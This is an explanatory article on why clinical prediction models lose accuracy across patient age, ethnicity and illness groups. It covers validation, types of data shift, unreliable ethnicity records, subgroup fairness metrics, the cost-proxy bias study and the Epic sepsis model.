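# How patient age, ethnicity and health conditions change the accuracy of clinical AI

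## What happens when a clinical model meets different patients

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance that they have an illness now, or that they will have a later event such as a heart attack or a death in hospital. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Developers build every model on data from particular patients, its development cohort, and doctors then use it on other people, its target population. The two groups often differ in age, ethnicity and existing illness. A model that worked well in its development cohort can do worse in the target population, and it is hard to predict how much worse.

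Some models predict risk from health records, and others read medical images. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) worked with both in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*. They used the records of 53,050 intensive-care patients, 3,334 of whom died in the unit, to predict those deaths. They also trained a neural network on a collection of 376,204 chest X-rays to assign 14 labels, including pneumonia, fracture and an enlarged heart. The developers of a records model choose its inputs and can see whether age or ethnicity is among them, but an image model works from pixels, and its developers may not know which features of the picture it relies on.

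### Development, internal validation and external validation

Researchers develop a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its estimates agree with what happened to the patients in the development cohort. The model fits chance patterns in that data as well as real ones, which is called overfitting, so it looks more accurate on those patients than it will be on others.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used trial data on 20,207 patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days of an injury. They built a model from four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten variables of random noise. With all the data, the model's AUROC was 0.815. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who died above a random survivor. They then repeatedly rebuilt the model on smaller samples and tested each version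 on the same patients used to build it. On the smallest samples, which began at 200 patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

Internal validation corrects for this optimism. Many developers hold back a random part of the cohort and test the model on it, but Collins and colleagues advise against this in most cases because it leaves too few patients for either building or testing the model. They prefer bootstrapping, in which the researcher draws patients at random from the cohort, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the cohort. The researcher then builds a new model on that sample and scores it on both the sample and the original cohort. The difference between the scores is one estimate of the optimism. The researcher repeats this about 500 times and subtracts the average difference from the original model's score on the cohort.

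The corrected figure is a fair estimate of accuracy only for new patients from the population that supplied the cohort. If a hospital admitted no children and few people over 85, every resampled copy of its data has the same gaps, so even an excellent internal result doesn't show how accurate the model is for either group.

To learn how a model performs on other patients, researchers need external validation, which means testing the finished model on people from another place, period or group. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes one example, Delphi-2M, which predicts rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its developers trained it on 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a British research database, then tested it on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters.

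Reviews show that accuracy often falls when models are tested on new patients, but by irregular amounts. Among models that predict kidney injury in intensive care, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that only a third of studies had tested their models externally. Where a comparison was possible, AUROC often dropped by nearly 0.05 to 0.1, frequently in models from a single hospital with little variety among its patients. For models that predict obesity in early childhood, *Accuracy of Using Weight and Length in Children under 24 mo* found changes from 0.06 higher to 0.20 lower when the new children differed substantially in their demographics. That range comes from three studies, so it is better evidence that the change is unpredictable than of its usual size. Accuracy can also hold steady. Collins and colleagues cite a model for deterioration in COVID-19,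 built on 74,944 adults in nine UK regions. Its developers left out one region at a time, rebuilt the model on the other eight and tested it on the ninth, and the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. However, all the patients were in the same country and health service during the same epidemic.

Researchers disagree about how much a good external result proves. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that hospitals should stop treating it as the decisive test. They note that researchers often pick external data for convenience, and that a commercial sepsis alert did far worse in later studies than its developer had reported. They propose instead that each site check a model before using it and keep checking for as long as the model is in use. Their main argument is that although measurements of the body might mean much the same everywhere, many models also use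 "operational inputs", facts about how a hospital delivers care, which differ between hospitals. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

Collins and colleagues still recommend external validation, but say a model needs a separate test for each population it is meant to serve. Good results in several places make success elsewhere more likely but don't guarantee it. They also say that an immediate external test may be unnecessary if the development cohort is large and truly represents the target population. In practice the two positions are similar, since both limit a result to the kind of patients it came from. Time matters as well as place. Zhou and colleagues found that the usual practice of mixing patients from all years and splitting them at random into training and test sets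 overstates how well a model will do once in use, yet none of the 23 papers at one 2022 conference on machine learning in health had tested models over time.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify the differences between a model's development cohort and its target population by which probability distribution changes. If *x* is the traits the model takes in and *y* is the illness or outcome, P(*y*|*x*) is the share of patients with traits *x* who have the outcome, which a risk model tries to estimate.

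In a **covariate shift**, the traits differ, so P(*x*) changes, while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. The standard case is a model built on younger patients and used on older ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had plenty of blood from patients but little from healthy men of their age, so it asked university students to donate as the healthy group. A classifier could tell the two sets of samples apart almost perfectly, but students and sick older men differ in many ways besides the disease, and a doctor would never need to tell them apart. Less extreme shifts also do harm. Even if the link between traits and illness is the same at 45 and at 85, a model with few 85-year-olds in its cohort has to extrapolate from younger people, and the result may be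 wrong.

A **prevalence shift** means that the illness becomes more or less common, so P(*y*) changes, while ill patients look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that during a pandemic, the same symptoms indicate the disease with a higher probability. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is nine times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. In an emergency department where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the odds before the X-ray are 1 to 9, and the shadow raises them to 9 to 9, a 50% chance of pneumonia. In a clinic where 1% have it, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same shadow means a chance of about 8%. A model from the emergency department would still report 50% there. This error is fairly easy to correct, because anyone who knows the new prevalence can rescale the odds.

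In a **concept shift**, the risk for patients with the same traits, P(*y*|*x*), changes for reasons that the model's inputs do not capture. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) covers the recurrence of bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. Two patients with identical records can have different risks because their hospitals follow different standards of care, or because their tumours differ in genetic changes that nobody recorded. To correct the model, developers need outcomes from the new patients or the missing variable; the new prevalence alone is not enough.

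Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, argue that several kinds of data shift usually occur together in medicine, and that naming the statistical type of shift does not reveal its cause. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Analysts see that the input data look different, assume a covariate shift and reweight the development cohort to resemble the new patients, but this helps little. The model fails because the second hospital uses different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the monitors. Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied models that predict death in one hospital and linked a loss of performance to the hospital's switch from a diagnosis coding system of about 13,000 codes to one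 of about 68,000, a change that can lower accuracy even when the patients are the same.

### How age, ethnicity and health conditions enter

A demographic shift is a difference in age, sex, ethnicity or similar traits between the patients used to develop a model and the patients it is meant for. It can lower accuracy in several ways, and more than one may apply at once.

Medical instruments can be less accurate for some patients than for others. A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, misses low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Any model that uses the readings will include these errors in its input.

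Case mix, meaning the range of ages, illnesses and severity in a group of patients, differs sharply between a hospital ward and a family doctor's surgery. Hospital patients are sicker, and often another doctor has already selected them for referral. Butler and colleagues warn that a model built on hospital patients may estimate risk wrongly in primary care, where people seek help earlier in an illness.

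The same recorded trait can mean different things depending on how patients are cared for and how clinics keep records. Butler and colleagues give the example of lung cancer in the UK, where people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked are offered screening and others are tested only when they see a doctor with symptoms. If screening were extended to more ages and to people who have never smoked, doctors would find some cancers before patients had lost much weight, so weight loss would become a weaker sign of the disease. Recording methods also differ. One clinic may weigh its patients while another asks them what they weigh, and scores that rely on judgement, such as the Glasgow coma scale for consciousness, vary with who does the scoring.

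The number of patients in a subgroup also matters. Developers usually fit a model to make its average error small, and a subgroup that makes up one patient in fifty has little effect on that average. The model can be inaccurate for that subgroup while its overall score stays high. This is also hard to detect, because a handful of patients gives a very uncertain estimate of accuracy. Collins and colleagues therefore ask for checks by sex and ethnic group, especially where samples are large enough to support them.

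Differences in accuracy are hardest to notice when they come from how the outcome was recorded. Developers often define an illness by a laboratory result and count untested patients as healthy. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* explains that if doctors test one racial group less often, more of that group's illness is recorded as health, and the model may perform differently by race as a result. Using a proxy for illness causes similar problems. *Health Equity and Ethical Considerations in Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that commercial algorithms which used the cost of care as a proxy understated the needs of Black patients, compared with White patients who had similar levels of chronic disease. Ordinary validation gives little protection against these errors, because if the reference standard, the outcome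 that testers take as correct, contains the same error as the development data, the model will score well for reproducing it.

### What race and ethnicity mean in hospital data

To test whether a model works equally well across ethnic groups, researchers need to know each patient's group, which they normally take from the health record. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct for describing and ranking people, and ethnicity as a socially and politically constructed term for people of similar national or regional background with a shared culture and history. Neither is a biological measurement. British data usually use the term "ethnicity", which refers to how people describe themselves.

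Ideally, patients report their own race and ethnicity, but hospital records may get this information another way. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, review evidence that clerks have filled it in from a patient's surname or appearance. They cite a New York health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% of whom had no race or ethnicity on record. Of the patients who entered their own, 66.5% chose something different from what was in the record. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) asked the families of 561 patients at a Kansas City children's hospital. The record matched the family's answer for about three in four children. Among children with more than one racial or ethnic identity, the record showed this for only 35%.

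England has more complete data but some of the same weaknesses. Family doctors' records there have no single ethnicity field. Staff enter a dated code, as they would for a diagnosis, so one patient can have conflicting codes. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* (Andrews, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) compared family doctors' and hospitals' entries for patients who had both. The entries matched for 96.9% of White patients and 34.8% of patients of Mixed ethnicity. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* (Pineda-Moncusí, Allery and colleagues, 2024) covered 61.8 million people. Family doctors' records had no ethnicity for 16.7% of them, and adding hospital records reduced this to 6.1%. The people still without an entry were younger, more often male and had fewer illnesses, so excluding them leaves a study with patients who are older, sicker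 and more often female.

English records allow more than 250 ethnic sub-groups, but researchers commonly merge them into five or six so that each is large enough to analyse. The merging follows conventions that change over time. The English census counted Chinese people under "Other" in 2001 and under "Asian" in 2021. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data, and many hospitals follow them. OMB (2024) combined the separate questions on race and ethnicity, encouraged people to choose several answers and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. That standard is still in effect, but OMB (2026) has delayed agencies' deadline for submitting their plans for it until March 2027, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that federal officials were considering not using the new categories. People also change their own answers.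 Hudson, van Staden and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, cite repeated US surveys in which about 4% of those who first gave their race as White later gave another answer, compared with 52% of those who first reported mixed race.

These errors affect any comparison of accuracy between groups. Assigning patients to the wrong group at random would tend to make a real difference look smaller than it is. But the errors are not random, and Cowden and colleagues point out that they can hide a disparity or create a false one.

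Even if every patient's race and ethnicity were recorded perfectly, those labels wouldn't explain why a model's accuracy differs between groups, because they are correlated with many other things. The National Academies list structural racism, living conditions, language, immigration status, skin pigmentation, known ancestry and genetic variation among these. For example, Americans have long thought of sickle cell disease as a "Black" disease, but the trait is common where malaria has been common, because it protects against malaria, and its carriers identify with various racial and ethnic groups. So when a model does worse for Black patients, the reason might be an oximeter that reads dark skin badly, a laboratory test that doctors ordered less often, or a cohort with few Black patients in it. A better oximeter would solve only the first of these problems. To tell them apart, researchers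 have to measure skin tone, testing rates and the number of patients in each group directly.

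## How accuracy is measured in patient groups

Once researchers know which group each patient belongs to, they have to choose which measure of accuracy to compare. A model can do equally well in two groups on one measure and much worse in one of them on a different measure.

### The basic measures

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an extensive operation and a conservative one. To do this, they need a threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. Experts often recommend 10%. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer (true positives, TP)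 and 164 did not (false positives, FP). Of the 316 women it did not flag, 296 had benign tumours (true negatives, TN) and 20 had cancer (false negatives, FN).

| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| False negative rate | 1 − sensitivity | 5% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| False positive rate | 1 − specificity | 36% |
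| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 72% |

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the illness, so a model that flagged everybody would score 100%. Specificity depends only on patients without it, so a model that flagged nobody would also score 100%. Even together they have a limitation, because both start from whether the patient is ill, which the doctor doesn't yet know. A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know the chance that the flag is right, which is the positive predictive value (PPV).

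The PPV changes with prevalence, the share of patients who have the illness. If *p* is the prevalence,

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common the illness is in the patient group, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% is used on 1,000 patients of whom 2% are ill, it flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 others, so its PPV is about 16%. If 20% are ill, it flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 others, and its PPV is 69%.

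Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure when an illness is rare. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* points out that a model can score highly by giving every patient the more common answer. For example, if 2% of patients are ill, a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate.

AUROC needs no threshold. To calculate it, researchers pair every ill patient with every patient without the illness:

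AUROC = (pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score) / (all pairs)

AUROC is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient with the condition and one without, in which the model gives the higher score to the patient with the condition. Ties count as half. The ADNEX data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, and the AUROC was 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are right. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, although no woman's estimate could then reach the 10% threshold. AUROC is lower when the patients in a group are all at similar risk, even if the model estimates each risk just as well.

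Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. A model is calibrated if, for every risk *r*,

P(ill | predicted risk = *r*) = *r*

The simplest check compares the predicted number of cases with the actual number. ADNEX's estimates added up to about 353 cancers among the 894 women, but 434 women had cancer, a ratio of actual to predicted cases of 1.23. A calibration plot gives more detail. Researchers sort patients by predicted risk into equal groups, for example ten, and plot each group's average prediction against the share who were ill. On this plot, ADNEX's estimates were too low across almost the whole range of predicted risk.

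A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If a model had given each of these women a risk of 49%, the prevalence in the study, its calibration would have been perfect, but surgeons could not have used it to tell which women were at higher risk. A model can also be well calibrated overall while its estimates are too high for one group and too low for another. The strictest standard is that predicted risks should be correct for every combination of patient traits. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unattainable in practice, but recommend separate calibration plots for subgroups as a step towards it.

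Net benefit, unlike these measures, shows whether using the model leads to better decisions. It weights each false positive according to the threshold. A surgeon who operates extensively when the risk of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. For ADNEX the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.44. Operating extensively on all the women gives 0.43, so the model is only slightly better at this threshold.

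### Comparing one group with another

Researchers compare groups by calculating the same measure in each and taking the difference or the ratio. A gap in false negative rates means the model misses a larger share of ill patients in one group, and a gap in false positive rates means it wrongly flags a larger share of healthy patients. The AUROC gap compares how well the model ranks patients by risk within each group. The calibration gap compares how closely predicted risks match actual rates, such as whether the outcome occurs in 20% of the patients given a 20% risk in both groups. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), Matos, Van Calster and colleagues counted 63 such measures, only 19 of them designed for health care.

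The gaps can disagree because they respond to different faults. Suppose a model ranks women as well as it ranks men, but its risk estimates for women are half what they should be. The AUROC gap is zero. At a shared threshold, the model misses a larger share of ill women than of ill men, but its false-positive rate is lower for women. For this reason, Matos and colleagues recommend using the AUROC gap only alongside a calibration check. They also warn that gaps of the same size can differ in importance, since a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 may have very different consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60.

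False positive rates are particularly easy to misread because they depend on who else is in the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains this using courts that detain defendants they consider dangerous. If a group gains many low-risk members, the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not have reoffended grows, so the false positive rate falls. Similarly, a hospital model's false positive rate for one ethnic group would fall if the hospital began testing many healthy people from that group, even though the model would treat each existing patient exactly as before.

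### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

This problem became widely known through a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016, ProPublica reporters examined COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of White defendants, a score whose high-risk ratings were right about equally often in both groups would wrongly rate more of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk.

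Her argument applies equally to illness. In a group of *N* patients with prevalence *p*, a model correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) × *N* ill patients, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly flags (1 − *p*) × FPR × *N* others, where FPR is the false positive rate. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

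FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. A model with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a PPV of 69% in a group where 20% of patients are ill. To reach the same PPV with the same sensitivity in a group where 2% are ill, its false positive rate would have to be 0.8% instead of 10%.

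Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for predicted risks, which needs no threshold. If a model is calibrated in a group, the predicted risks of all its members add up to the number who are ill. Let *y* be the average predicted risk of the ill patients and *x* that of the others. Per member of the group,

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, and therefore *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

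A further condition is that the ill patients have the same average risk, *y*, in both groups and that the others have the same average risk, *x*. This is the equivalent of equal error rates for a model that predicts risks. If the prevalence differs, both equations can hold only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly, giving every ill patient a risk of 100% and everyone else a risk of 0%. For example, if ill patients average 60% in both groups, the others must average 10% in a group where 20% of patients are ill, but 0.8% in a group where 2% are. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

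Changing the threshold for one group can bring its error rates close to another group's, but it creates other differences between them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score in two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 50%, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% changes its rates to 26.9% and 26.6%, close to those of the first group. But its PPV drops from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% in the first group, and a person with a 40% risk is now flagged in the second group but not in the first.

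Most serious illnesses are more common at some ages than at others, so some conflict of this kind is normal in medicine. Matos and colleagues describe intensive-care models that had higher false positive rates for older patients, for Black patients and for women. For the older patients at least, the higher rate is roughly what one would expect of a well-calibrated model, because more of them die, so it isn't evidence of a fault by itself. But if a group has both more false alarms and more missed cases, prevalence is a poor explanation, because the model is separating ill from healthy patients less well in that group.

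The preferable kind of equality depends on how doctors use the model. If they act directly on the predicted risk, calibration within each group matters more. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

### How an average can hide a group

A model's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities in the subgroups, each weighted by its share of the ill patients. If a subgroup makes up a share *x* of the ill patients and the overall sensitivity is *S*, the worst case for the subgroup is that the model catches every ill patient outside it, so that all the misses fall inside. The lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is then

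1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

or zero if that comes out negative. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, applied the formula to a commercial program that reads chest X-rays. Across 27 studies its average sensitivity was 84%, and on average 47% of the patients were women. Of every 100 ill patients, the program missed 16. If 47 were women and all 16 misses were among them, it caught 31 of 47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the ill patients, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero.

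Walston and colleagues used women's share of all patients, but they should have used women's share of the patients who were ill. The two are equal only if the illness is equally common in men and women. The result is also an upper limit on how much worse the program could have been for women, and nothing in the 27 studies suggests that the gap was that large. It shows that an overall figure guarantees little about each group when studies don't report results by group, as most published tests of commercial radiology programs don't.

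An overall AUROC can overstate a model's accuracy within patient groups, because many of the patient pairs it compares come from different groups. A model that predicted death from age band alone would give everyone in a band the same score, so its AUROC within each band would be 0.5, no better than guessing. Its overall AUROC would still be well above 0.5, because older patients die more often than younger ones.

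In practice the gaps are usually smaller than these limits, and harder to interpret. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on records from an American intensive-care unit to predict which patients would die in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall and 0.86 among Black patients. The difference looked much larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV and sensitivity across all thresholds and was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. However, this measure tends to be lower where the outcome is rarer, and 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain even if the model worked equally well for Black patients.

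### How many patients a comparison needs

To show how uncertain an accuracy figure is, researchers give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. What matters for sensitivity is the number of ill patients, not the number of patients. A common approximation for the number needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*)/*d*²

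where *S* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error on each side. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 139.

Walston and colleagues reached the same number with a more exact formula, for programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In one study, from Lesotho and South Africa, 10% of patients had the disease. At that prevalence, the study would have needed 2,798 patients to include 139 ill men and 139 ill women. It had 1,232, which would include only about 60 ill patients of each sex. If a program caught 90% of 60 ill women, the confidence interval would run from about 80% to 95%, and a doctor could not tell whether the program met a target of 90% or fell well short. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in the review, 14 were probably too small for a comparison by sex. Comparisons that involve a small ethnic group are harder still, because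 the two sexes were roughly equal in number.

Even with 139 ill patients of each sex, a study could easily miss a true difference of five percentage points in sensitivity. The estimate for each sex has a margin of error of five points, and these uncertainties combine to give the difference a margin of about seven.

A test that finds no significant difference in a small group doesn't show that accuracy is equal there. In Roller and colleagues' intensive-care data, a model's AUROC was 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.89 for White patients, but Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data. A test based on resampling the patients found no significant difference between these two groups, between men and women, or between White and Asian patients. It did find that the model was significantly better for White patients than for Black patients. According to Matos and colleagues, fairness studies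 rarely report confidence intervals, so their readers can't tell a real gap from noise.

Comparing accuracy across many patient groups increases the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where there is no real difference, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false finding is 64%. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results, demanding stronger evidence for each, or checking an unexpected gap in new patients. Stronger evidence requires more patients, so it is hard to get for small groups.

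Patients also belong to several groups at once, and checking each trait separately can miss a problem. Suppose there are 100 ill patients in each of four groups, and a model catches 70 of the Black women, 90 of the Black men, 90 of the White women and 70 of the White men. Its sensitivity is 80% for women, men, Black patients and White patients, but it is only 70% for Black women and White men, compared with 90% for the other two groups. Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman, whose disadvantages might not show up in separate checks of age, race and sex. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations. With 139 ill patients in each, at 10% prevalence, a study would need about 69,500 patients, and many more if some combinations are rare.

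Matos and colleagues favour a minimum standard for every group over equal performance across groups. One reason is that developers can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which helps nobody. A minimum standard is also easier to apply to a small group. The hospital can check whether the lower end of that group's confidence interval is acceptable, and if it isn't, the model needs testing on more patients from that group before anyone relies on it.

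### When the reference standard is itself skewed

All these measures assume that the reference standard is right in every group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in detail a case where it wasn't, involving one of the commercial algorithms that used cost as a proxy for illness. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. American health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need when choosing patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

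The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. The scores could be accurate for cost but not for health because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

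To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study measured health by counting chronic conditions. Like cost, though less so, this count can make patients who see doctors less often look healthier than they are, because they have fewer diagnoses. If that applied to the Black patients, the real gap was larger than the one the study measured. The researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

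*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional assessment would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured outcome. Matos and colleagues suggest that a measure that doesn't rely on the recorded outcome might have revealed the disparity earlier. The simplest such measure, which compares how often the model selects each group, would have missed it. Black patients were 17.7% of those selected automatically but only 11.9% of the whole sample, so they would have seemed over-represented. Comparing selection rates among patients with the same number of chronic conditions could have exposed the gap.

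Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the outcome they predicted. The choice of outcome greatly changed the share of Black patients among the 3% of patients with the highest scores. That share was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and this gap shrank by 84% when the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost.

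Age can also skew a reference standard. Roller and colleagues also tested a model that sorts patients by urgency in a German emergency department, treating the staff's decisions as correct. When they checked those decisions by hand, about 30% were wrong, and they note that staff tend to rate children as more urgent than they are. The model's results differed most from the average among children and the very old. Without a better record of how urgent each case was, researchers can't say how much of that difference comes from the model's errors and how much from the staff's.

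## A sepsis alert in hospitals with sicker patients

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics and fluids work best when doctors give them early, but the early signs are easy to misread. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, lists fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count as signs, and all of these can have other causes.

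Many American hospitals run software that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis. One of the most widely used programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also sells the software hospitals use to store patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. The model gives each adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, the software alerts doctors and nurses.

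### Version 1

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits), according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

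In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

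Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and hadn't tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. It also said the alerts would have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the main finding, the low AUROC. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases.

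A better reason to doubt the comparison is that Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters by scoring the model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a test for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score often meant that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's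 could therefore come from the method of testing, and the two figures alone are weak evidence of how Michigan's patients affected the model's accuracy.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) used one method to compare nine hospitals in the same network, covering more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, where more patients had several health conditions and where more had cancer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other signs and symptoms of very sick people. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

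In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals. At the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two where the rate was below 5%, it was 0.72. There was little pattern among the hospitals in between. One with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, and another with 8.2% had 0.70. The link between the AUROC and the sepsis rate therefore comes largely from the two hospitals with the most sepsis.

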